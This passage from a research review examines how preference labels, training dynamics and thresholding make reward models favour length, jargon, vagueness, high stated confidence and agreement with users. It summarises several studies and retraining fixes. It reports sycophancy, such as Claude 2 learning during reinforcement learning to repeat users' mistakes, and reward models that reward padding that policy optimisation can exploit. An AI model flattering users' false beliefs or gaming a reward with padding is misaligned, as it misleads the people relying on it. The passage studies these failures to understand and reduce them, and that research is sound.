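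Under strong optimisation, rare answers with very high scores can matter more than average scores. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher mean score, and at β = 0.5 their share rises to 60%. At β = 2 it falls to 3%, because the few high-scoring corrections now outweigh the agreeing answers. The same effect can increase sycophancy if the rare high scorers are agreeing answers.

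Best-of-*N* selection obeys a similar rule, except that an answer's rank replaces the size of its score. If *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in the behaviour's frequency is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

When *N* is large, $U^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the top-ranked answers, so the outcome depends on which behaviours are common among those answers.

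### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the optimisation part of this theory with factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark. Some prompts included a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers with the model instructed to back the user and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

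The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Challenging the model's first answer produced slightly more of these cases than hinting at an answer.

The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of best-of-*N* selection. As *N* grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher mean score, and less often on the other prompts. Some link was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the selected answers came from a different language model, which was not instructed to agree with the user or correct them, so the gap might not have carried over.

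The 30–40% figure is less reliable as a measure of how much reward models reward agreement itself. The two sets of instructions probably changed the answers' style as well as the position they took, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or positive tone. Some of the gaps could come from a reward model giving higher scores to an encouraging tone. At least one prompt had no false belief to correct, since it was a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue.

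The experiment also did not measure $B(x)$, which matters more for tracing the bias. Measuring it would require people to choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects, for the same prompts. The three reward models had learned from limited data, so the gaps could come from the labels, from errors in learning or from the backbones. The proof doesn't identify the source either, because it assumes that learning is free of errors.

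Shapira and colleagues take their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by other models. If learning errors produce much of the gap, changing the source of the feedback will remove less of it than their theory suggests.

### Exaggeration from yes-or-no choices

A reward model that fits its labels perfectly can still appear to exaggerate their biases. Suppose the longer answer wins 55.7% of comparisons, as in WebGPT, and the labels contain no other information. A perfectly calibrated model, whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, gives the longer answer a 55.7% chance of winning in every pair. But if we count only which answer scores higher, the longer one wins 100% of the time. The correlation between being longer and being chosen is 2 × 0.557 − 1 = 0.11 in the labels and 1.0 in the model's rankings.

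The length bonus is still the correct 0.23, and the reward model has not overfit. The thresholding effect has turned a slight preference for longer answers into a unanimous one, because a ranking shows only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

The effect shrinks as the model learns more about the answers. In the table, longer answers always receive a bonus of 0.23, and the model also detects quality differences unrelated to length. These differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their spread is given as a standard deviation in log-odds.

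| Spread of the quality differences | Labels favour the longer answer | Model ranks the longer answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (length only) | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 55.6% | 78% |
| 1 | 54.7% | 59% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 53% |

The model is perfect in every row and gives length the same weight. With a spread of 1, it can predict about two-thirds of the labels, and the exaggeration falls to about four percentage points. Large thresholding effects are therefore most likely where a reward model can detect few differences between the answers besides length, for instance when both are fluent and the facts are hard to check.

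Researchers have found the same problem in classifiers. In one set of photographs, 67% of the people cooking were women, but a model trained on it predicted that the cook was a woman 83% of the time. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the model gave gender too much weight or merely guessed the more common answer whenever a picture was unclear.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018), which describes the cooking example, shows that the second explanation can apply even to the best possible classifier. In one case, measurements for two classes follow overlapping bell curves with means half a standard deviation apart, and 75% of cases belong to one class. The most accurate classifier assigns about 99% of cases to that class, and making it choose the smaller class more often would lower its accuracy. The effect disappears if the classes are equally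 common.

Preference data can be treated as a binary classification problem if we put the longer answer first in every pair and ask whether the first answer wins. If longer answers usually win, "yes" is the more common class. Leino and colleagues measure amplification by counting yes-or-no predictions, so their measure combines the effects of thresholding and of errors in the learned weights.

Thresholding is harmful whenever someone acts on the ranking, and best-of-*N* selection uses only the ranking. If the reward model is already right, retraining it would not help, so the fix would be to change how developers use its scores.

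### How limited data adds weight

Leino and colleagues also found amplification that does come from learning. They generated artificial data with two equally common classes, so the best classifier would favor neither class. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and many weak, noisy features all pointed to the first class. They then trained a logistic regression model, which uses the same loss as a reward model. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also underlies neural network training.

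When trained on only 100 to 1,000 examples, the classifiers gave the weak features too much weight and predicted the first class too often. This bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more data. Each weight was only slightly too large, but the errors added up because they were all in the same direction.

In an image network that labelled faces as attractive or not, the researchers' method of deleting such features removed 95% of the prediction bias. Accuracy did not fall across their experiments, because the extra weight had not helped prediction. With thresholding, by contrast, any correction reduces accuracy.

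A reward model may face a similar situation. Word count, headings, worked examples and a lack of hedging may each weakly predict raters' choices, and they tend to occur together in long, polished answers. If a reward model gives each one slightly too much weight, such answers could receive a large combined bonus. This is an analogy, however, because Leino and colleagues did not study preference data, and their logistic regressions were trained from scratch, whereas a reward model starts from a backbone that already represents text.

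Later research on classifiers suggests that amplification depends on several features of training. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Hall and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study and found that amplification varied with model capacity, training set size and training length. More data did not always reduce it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite Wang and Russakovsky, who found that amplification depends partly on how hard the group is to recognise compared with the class the model is meant to predict. This difference in difficulty is extreme for a reward model, which can detect length far more easily than accuracy.

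### Features that go along with quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model but uses the same logistic loss as reward models. Its equations also cover reward models. The paper separates the features that determine an answer's true value from "spurious" features that only correlate with it, and identifies two ways training can give weight to the spurious ones.

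A reward model can learn to favor a surface feature in two ways. The first is mean spurious bias, where the chosen answers have more of the feature on average. The second is leakage, where the feature is correlated with quality, so some of the weight that belongs to quality can end up on it.

A case with one measure of quality and one of length shows how the two interact. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$ be the average lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one in quality and in length, each on a scale where the typical difference between two answers is 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two differences. As long as score differences stay small, the weight on length that best fits unlimited data is

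$$w_\ell=\frac{2(\mu_\ell-\rho\mu_q)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\mu_q=0.2$ and ρ = 0.5, chosen answers would lead by 0.1 in length just because better answers are longer. If their actual lead is 0.15, length gets a weight of 0.13. If their lead is zero, the weight is −0.27, because raters who choose better answers without choosing longer ones must be penalising length. A dataset in which the chosen answer is longer exactly half the time can therefore train a reward model to penalise length, which may help explain why some newer reward models give wordy answers lower scores.

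Moya and colleagues prove that if either mechanism is present, surface features receive some weight for all but a vanishingly small set of possible averages and correlations, even with unlimited data. One of the exceptions is very important for tracing the bias. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge only quality, then quality fully explains the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers, so $\mu_\ell=\rho\mu_q$. The two mechanisms then cancel and length gets no weight. The perfect-fit argument gives the same result without assuming small score differences.

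*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the research, makes the stronger claim that ordinary training will put weight on how good an answer looks even if the preference data are unlimited and perfectly match how good the answer is. This is too general, because unbiased Bradley–Terry raters are an exception. A perfect fit gives length extra weight only if raters reward length, if their choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, or if the network cannot detect some of the quality that raters see and uses length as a proxy.

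### Weight that appears early in training

Before a reward model reaches its best fit, it can give a surface feature more weight than the labels support. Moya and colleagues show that the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much higher the chosen answers score on that feature, on average, than the rejected ones. In the example with unbiased raters, the chosen answers score 0.2 higher on quality and 0.1 higher on length, so length starts with half as much weight as quality, although its correct weight is zero.

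Later gradient descent steps correct the error slowly. In the same example, length still has a third as much weight as quality when quality has reached 59% of its final weight. When quality has reached 96% of its final weight, length has about 4% as much weight as quality.

Moya and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with five quality features, five surface features and 10,000 pairs whose labels depended only on quality. The weight on the surface features rose past the value their formula predicted, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have found a bias that did not come from the raters.

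The logistic loss may prolong the effect. Each pair influences training in proportion to 1 − σ(*m*), where *m* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2. Once the model scores the chosen answer much higher because it is longer, the pair has little influence left, so the model learns little about quality from it. Earlier studies of classifiers, which Moya and colleagues cite, call this gradient starvation. Pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen keep their influence and counteract the preference for length, but they may be scarce.

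Reward models usually see each preference pair only once, so training may end while some of the early weight on length remains. How much remains depends on the size of the dataset, the learning rate and how much harder quality is to detect than length, so the theory gives no general figure.

More data did not fix the problem in a small neural network. The network received scrambled combinations of quality and surface features and had to learn which mattered. With the correlation between the two reversed, it picked the better option only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. The simple formula cannot explain this by itself, but the result would make sense if the surface features were easier for the network to extract and it relied on them throughout.

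They also trained a small Llama language model to recommend hotels. A hotel's value depended on features such as price, distance and star rating, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were only correlated with it. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. No rater preferred large lobbies, so any preference the model had for them could only have come from learning to predict the labels.

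This is good evidence that training can make a reward model rely on surface features without any rater bias. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary reward models, because the irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's value, whereas length and quality are far less closely linked in real answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hotel task in which the value also included a fixed random term. If the irrelevant details helped to predict that term, a perfect fit would have used them too.

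### Telling amplification from thresholding

Distinguishing an inherited length bias from an exaggerated one requires the sizes of the reward model's scores as well as their order. One method is to convert each score difference into a probability with the sigmoid function and average the probabilities that the longer answer wins. For a calibrated model, this average matches the share of labels that favour the longer answer. If the labels favour it 55.7% of the time and length is the only signal, a model that adds 0.23 to the longer answer's score gives a matching average of 55.7%, while a model that adds 0.60 gives 64.6%. Both models rank the longer answer first in every pair, so counting rankings could not distinguish them.

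The other method compares coefficients on the log-odds scale. A researcher fits a logistic regression to the human choices, with length and measures of quality as predictors, and then regresses the reward model's score differences on the same predictors. A larger coefficient for length in the second regression suggests real amplification. Turning the scores into choices before the second regression would bring back the thresholding effect.

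The predictors must be the same in both regressions. In the last row of the table above, the labels favour the longer answer only 52.6% of the time, because large differences in quality decide most pairs. Calculating the length bonus from that share alone gives 0.10, less than half the true 0.23. Compared with 0.10, a perfect reward model would seem to have more than doubled the raters' preference for length. The length-only bonuses calculated earlier for WebGPT and Chatbot Arena may be too low for the same reason.

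The overall scale of the scores also needs checking. If a reward model doubles every score difference, its coefficients for length and quality both double. The model is then overconfident in general, rather than biased toward length in particular. Rescaling the scores to fit held-out human labels removes this overconfidence from the comparison. Without rescaling, doubling the scores affects policy optimisation in the same way as doubling β.

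Moya and colleagues propose a measure called spurious energy, which covers several surface features at once. It is the average square of the part of the score difference that comes from those features. Squaring stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it also gives the same energy to a model that rewards length and one that penalises it equally. Some energy is expected if raters like length, so the measure shows amplification only when compared with the same quantity for the labels.

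The two methods can disagree when a reward model uses length as a proxy for quality it cannot detect. The model's average probability may match the labels exactly, while a regression that controls for human-judged quality finds a length bonus that the raters never gave. Such a model will prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

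## Studies that compare human judgments with trained reward models

The most direct way to look for amplification is to have people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers. If the models favour a surface feature much more than the people do, those people's preferences cannot explain the difference. The training labels still might, because they may come from other judges or from comparisons between other kinds of answers.

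### Five features, judged by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 counterfactual pairs for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used human-written questions about language technology research, which need specific answers.

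GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to have more of the feature. For length, for example, the researchers told it to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues devised this method to cancel out accidental changes, such as corrected typos.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. For four of the features, the raters were online workers in the United States and Britain, who earned $1 for a task of three to four minutes and had to justify their choice. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. They presumably knew the experiment's purpose, so their votes are weaker evidence than outsiders' votes would be.

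The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Two used a Gemma backbone and two a Llama backbone, and all were trained on the Skywork collection. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models (average) | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
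| Sycophancy | about 50% | at or below the human rate | 40.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | far below the models' rate | about 61% | over 50% |

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The gap was wide for jargon, vagueness and length, but there was almost none for structure. The reward models favored answers that agreed with the user no more than people did. Agreement here meant a validating tone, so this was a milder test than the one by Fein and colleagues, who put wrong suggestions in their questions.

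The researchers also calculated the correlation between the difference in a feature between two answers and the choice. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. For length alone, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the models. If the longer version had always exceeded the shorter one by the same amount, a 60.1% preference for longer answers would have produced a correlation of only about 0.20 in randomly ordered pairs. The models must therefore have chosen the longer version more consistently when the difference in length was large.

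The disagreement rates depend on how lopsided the preferences are. Two judges who each choose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, will disagree on only 19% of pairs. The 12.6% disagreement for structure is still better than chance, but by less than it first appears. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would produce 49% disagreement, and the actual figure was slightly higher. The models' choices therefore did not help predict which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

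The human votes were also noisy. The paper's measure of agreement between raters counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could. These raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with the majority of three such votes. The overall shares are more reliable than the votes on single pairs. The 33.7% for length is based on the 89 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to show that these raters leaned towards the shorter version.

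### What could have produced the gap

The thresholding effect cannot explain the results for length or jargon, because it strengthens whichever preference is already in the majority. For length, it would move people's 33.7% closer to zero, not up to 60.1%. For jargon, which people clearly disliked, it would have moved the reward models further from indifference, but they were close to indifferent.

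So the reward models had not simply learned the preferences of people like these raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training magnifies slight patterns in the data. To test this, they examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Length correlated with the Skywork labels about as weakly as it did with people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. But its correlation with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs was 0.67.

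The paper treats the Skywork labels as human, but the earlier breakdown of the collection showed that people's judgments of quality decided fewer than one in eleven of them. This matters most for jargon, which the labels slightly favoured but the raters disliked. The labels may reflect the preferences of an earlier reward model. If so, a reward model that copied them faithfully would differ from people without having amplified any preference in its training data.

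The 0.67 figure is also hard to compare with the weak correlation in the training data, because the two describe different kinds of pairs. The answers in an ordinary training pair may differ in accuracy, relevance, tone and much else, and these differences decide most of the labels, so length can have a real effect and still correlate only weakly with the outcome. The researchers removed most of these other differences from the rewritten pairs, so the same length bonus decides far more of the choices. The same weight on length can therefore produce a low correlation in the training data and a high one in the rewritten pairs.

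A reward model could also have learned a pattern that holds in its training data and then applied it where it does not hold. In the earlier example, a length bonus of 0.41 was correct because the longer answer was better in 60% of the pairs whose quality the model could not measure. When GPT-4o pads an answer without adding information, people see that the extra words are useless and choose the shorter version. The reward model cannot distinguish padding from information, so it still adds 0.41 and scores the longer version higher. The model has failed to detect quality, but it has given length only the weight that the labels supported. The error still matters to developers because policy optimisation can lead a language model to produce this kind of padding.

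The weak correlation in the Skywork sample is evidence against this explanation because it suggests that longer answers were not usually chosen. However, the paper gives a single correlation for a collection that combines very different sources. One source, OffsetBias, was designed to counter a preference for length, so its pairs could cancel out a positive correlation in the rest. Calculating the correlation separately for each source would help settle the question.

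Part of the reward models' apparent preference for vague answers may be due to formatting. Reward models score lists higher, and in the example that the paper prints, the vague answer is a list of labelled bullet points while the specific answer is ordinary prose. However, people like lists too, and the judges of that pair still chose the specific answer.

Three general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the same pairs. Like the Skywork reward models, they differed from people most on length and vagueness, so peculiarities of the Skywork labels are less likely to be the whole cause. On sycophancy, the general-purpose models chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models did not exceed the human rate. Training a language model to judge answers evidently does not automatically produce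 a strong preference for agreement.

An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that evidence suggests these biases come from artifacts in human training data. The later version calls the connection between training data and the biases "poorly understood", which is closer to what the experiments established.

### Retraining against the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by training the reward models further. They found Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs were enough for each feature, though for structure and jargon they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

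Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and models chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
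|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Disagreement rose for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%, and for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did, and agreeable answers less often, so a penalty moved them away from human preferences. The confidence intervals for both increases and for the small improvement on length include zero. Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clearly distinguishable from chance.

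After this repair, the reward models chose the longer version 15.2 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points. If every changed choice went from the longer version to the shorter one, changes that made the models agree with people account for about 9.3 of the 15.2 points, and changes that made them disagree account for the other 5.9. About 61% of the changes would then match people's preferences, which is lower than the 66% of all pairs in which people preferred the shorter version. The training seems to have lowered the general bonus for length without making the models better at recognising when extra length is useful.

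We might expect this from how the researchers built the new pairs. The feature appears only in the losing answer, so the models get no examples in which an answer with a list or a technical term is the better one. The losing answer was also worse before GPT-4o rewrote it, so the pair does not isolate the feature.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. The models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%, and their preference for vagueness fell from about 61% to 38.5%. The average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

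The repair does not show where the biases came from, because examples that penalise jargon will reduce the weight on jargon whether the bias came from the labels, the training or the backbone.

### Pairs the model has and has not seen

Rewritten pairs are unusual, but *What do Reward Models Memorize?* studied how reward models treat ordinary ones, using human choices from PRISM (57,900 pairs) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. They left each participant's choices out of five subsets and included them in the other twenty. For any pair, they could then compare how well the twenty models trained on it and the five others predicted the choice.

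They next measured 84 features of each answer, including length, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, and added information about the participants and the models that wrote the answers. A small neural network used this data to predict how well the reward models would do on each pair. The researchers then estimated how much each group of features contributed to those predictions. Larger numbers in the table mean larger contributions.

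| Group of features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community Alignment, seen | Community Alignment, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strength of people's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |

Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for seen ones. The reward models did well on unseen pairs when people had chosen the longer or more complex answer. They did badly when people had chosen the simpler one, and had to memorise those exceptions. In PRISM, the choices that the models got right only after training on them often favoured very brief answers, some only one word long.

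The researchers conclude that reward models overgeneralise simple rules such as "longer is better". They may be right, but a well-calibrated model could produce the same pattern. For example, a reward model might memorise every choice in its training data and predict choices on new pairs from length alone. In PRISM, picking the longer answer matches 57.7% of the choices. On unseen pairs, the model would therefore be correct to give the chosen answer a probability of 57.7% when it is longer and 42.3% when it is shorter. On seen pairs, length would make no difference because the model had memorised the choices. Length would thus matter more on unseen pairs, even though the model gave it exactly the weight that the labels support. To demonstrate overgeneralisation, the researchers would need to compare the models' predicted probabilities for the longer answer with how often people chose it.

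The sampling of answer pairs may affect a reward model when the answers come from different language models. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models that wrote PRISM's answers in nearly the same order as people's scores did, so a reward model could do fairly well by recognising the style of the more popular models. If those models also wrote longer answers, the reward model could attribute some of their quality to length. This cannot fully explain the use of length, because a single language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, and length and complexity still mattered twice as much for unseen pairs there.

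The second row of the table also shows that training improved the models' predictions most where people had a strong preference. The researchers would rather see a model get the obvious cases right by general rules and memorise the subtle ones. In PRISM, the result is partly due to the training objective, which included the strength of each preference. Training on Community Alignment did not use this information, yet the pattern was even stronger there.

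The main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes encourage memorisation, so the difference between seen and unseen pairs is probably larger than in ordinary reward model training. The contributions in the table are associations, as the researchers acknowledge. The "complexity" group combines nine measures, including word variety and sentence length, so its contribution cannot be attributed to length alone.

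### Convincing answers that agree with a false belief

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared human judgments with those of a reward model used by a leading developer. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest.

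Each misconception had three answers: one that agreed with the user persuasively, one that briefly corrected the user, and one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement higher than the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation higher than the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

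Five people then compared each persuasive agreement with the full correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not judge the brief corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. A person who wanted an informative answer might also have chosen a detailed, well-written false answer over a bare contradiction, at least without knowing that the answer was false.

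The experiment was deliberately hard for both the reward model and the raters. To make the agreement persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each answer and kept the one that scored highest with another of Anthropic's reward models. Selection on this scale favours answers that the scoring model overrates. If the Claude 2 reward model shared some of those errors, its preference for agreement would be higher on these answers than on typical ones. The raters could not use the internet or check facts in other ways, because the researchers wanted to know how well people can supervise answers outside their expertise.

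The raters were also not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. They had no reason to feel flattered by the agreement, so when they chose it, they had probably found the argument convincing. This fits the shortcut account better than the idea that raters like to be agreed with. Better fact-checking tools might have changed their choices. The experiment provides little evidence about products in which users rate answers to their own questions.

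Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to provide them. With this addition, and without any new labels, using the model's scores to pick the best of several answers led to less sycophantic choices. The model must therefore have been able to distinguish truth from agreement better than its ordinary scores suggested, so an inability to tell them apart cannot fully explain its mistakes. The experiment does not show whether the human labels or something else caused the model to give truth too little weight.

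Even the ordinary scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model made the selected answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users liked. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so the researchers think pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning also contributed.

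"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite or authoritative each answer was. A regression on these features alone predicted 71.3% of new human choices, while a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

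Later work makes the case that sycophancy comes from human labels look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured validation in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper describes "localized agreement pressure" that depends on the subject, how open the user is to correction and how the labels were collected. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

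Counting the agreeable answers that raters preferred can overstate how much they reward flattery, because some of those answers agreed with users who were right. A reward model that cannot distinguish users' correct claims from incorrect ones may still learn to favour agreement in general. That would be the same kind of error as rewarding padding because longer answers are often more informative.

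### Stated confidence

The evidence on confidence is less complete because the main early study tested only models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and attached a random confidence score to each answer. In one test, they compared two versions of the same answer, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured the version with the high score, whether the answer had originally been chosen or rejected.

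Rewarding high confidence is reasonable when the answer is good, but the models also rewarded it in answers that people or other judges had rejected. When the researchers attached high confidence scores to the rejected answers and low ones to the chosen answers, the models picked many more of the rejected answers than before. One of the models tested was ArmoRM, which produced most of the labels in the Skywork collection.

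Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no such confidence scores. Raters therefore could not have directly taught the models to prefer a 9 to a 2. The preference could have generalized from something raters rewarded, such as answers without hedging. It could also have come from the backbone, since a high number after a piece of text often means a good review. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and people did not judge the same pairs.

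A small amount of further training largely corrected the fault. The researchers attached high and low confidence scores to both answers in existing preference pairs, then trained the reward model to favour high confidence in the chosen answer and low confidence in the rejected one. Afterwards it preferred low confidence in rejected answers, and its performance on the original pairs barely changed. The existing labels already contained enough information about quality to teach the model when confidence was deserved, but the original training data had never linked confidence to quality.

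On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained with ordinary PPO, and it solved 2.73 percentage points more of the problems. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

Fein and colleagues' more recent tests with hedged and unhedged wrong answers show that the problem extends beyond numerical scores. Hedging is much closer to what raters see in ordinary preference pairs, so a preference against it more plausibly comes from human labels. To find out whether the reward models exaggerate this preference, researchers would need people to choose between the same hedged and unhedged answers, both with and without a way to check them.

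## Experiments that change the preference labels

A finished reward model can judge answers differently from people because of its preference labels, its backbone or its training procedure. An experiment can isolate the effect of the labels by changing only the preference pairs and training again with the same backbone and procedure. If reducing the skew in the labels also weakens the bias, the labels were contributing to it. If the bias persists despite the change, something else is enough to sustain it.

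Researchers can delete pairs, add pairs, reverse choices or give some pairs more weight. Each change affects more than the bias. For example, deleting pairs in which the longer answer won also removes any information those pairs contained about accuracy. A retrained model's accuracy therefore matters as well as its bias.

### Balancing the data by length

In an early experiment of this kind, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model into a reward model on each of three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs that no rater judged.

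They measured length bias by generating eight answers to each prompt, calculating the correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaging over prompts. They then balanced the training data so that, within each 10-token band of length gaps, the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus pairs.

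| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (raters) | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

The correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT does not by itself show amplification. Scores leave out the randomness of individual choices, and, as with the thresholding effect, a small, correct length bonus can account for most of the variation in scores if the model detects little else. WebGPT had the smallest skew but the highest correlation, and the reward model was also least accurate on it.

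Balancing removed the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the skew in the labels helped to cause it. Theory predicts the same result. For small score differences, the earlier formula for the best weight on length has a counterpart for quality, $w_q = 2(\mu_q-\rho\mu_\ell)/(1-\rho^2)$. Together they give the covariance between score and length:

$$w_\ell+\rho w_q=2\mu_\ell.$$

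In balanced data, chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, so $\mu_\ell$ is zero and scores should be uncorrelated with length, whatever the correlation ρ between length and quality. If longer answers are better, the reward model has to penalise length enough to cancel the credit they earn for quality, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

The WebGPT result is weaker evidence than the Stack result. The balanced WebGPT model was 52.6% accurate, which is barely better than guessing and worse than always choosing the longer answer. A model that has learned almost nothing will not have much of a length bias either. The balanced Stack model still predicted 61.9% of choices correctly, so it must have learned something besides length.

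Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness labels. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this model did not make answers longer. They suggest that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. The prompts and answers differed as well as the labels, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the labels, but it shows that reward model training does not always produce a preference for length.

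### Why balancing failed on RLCD

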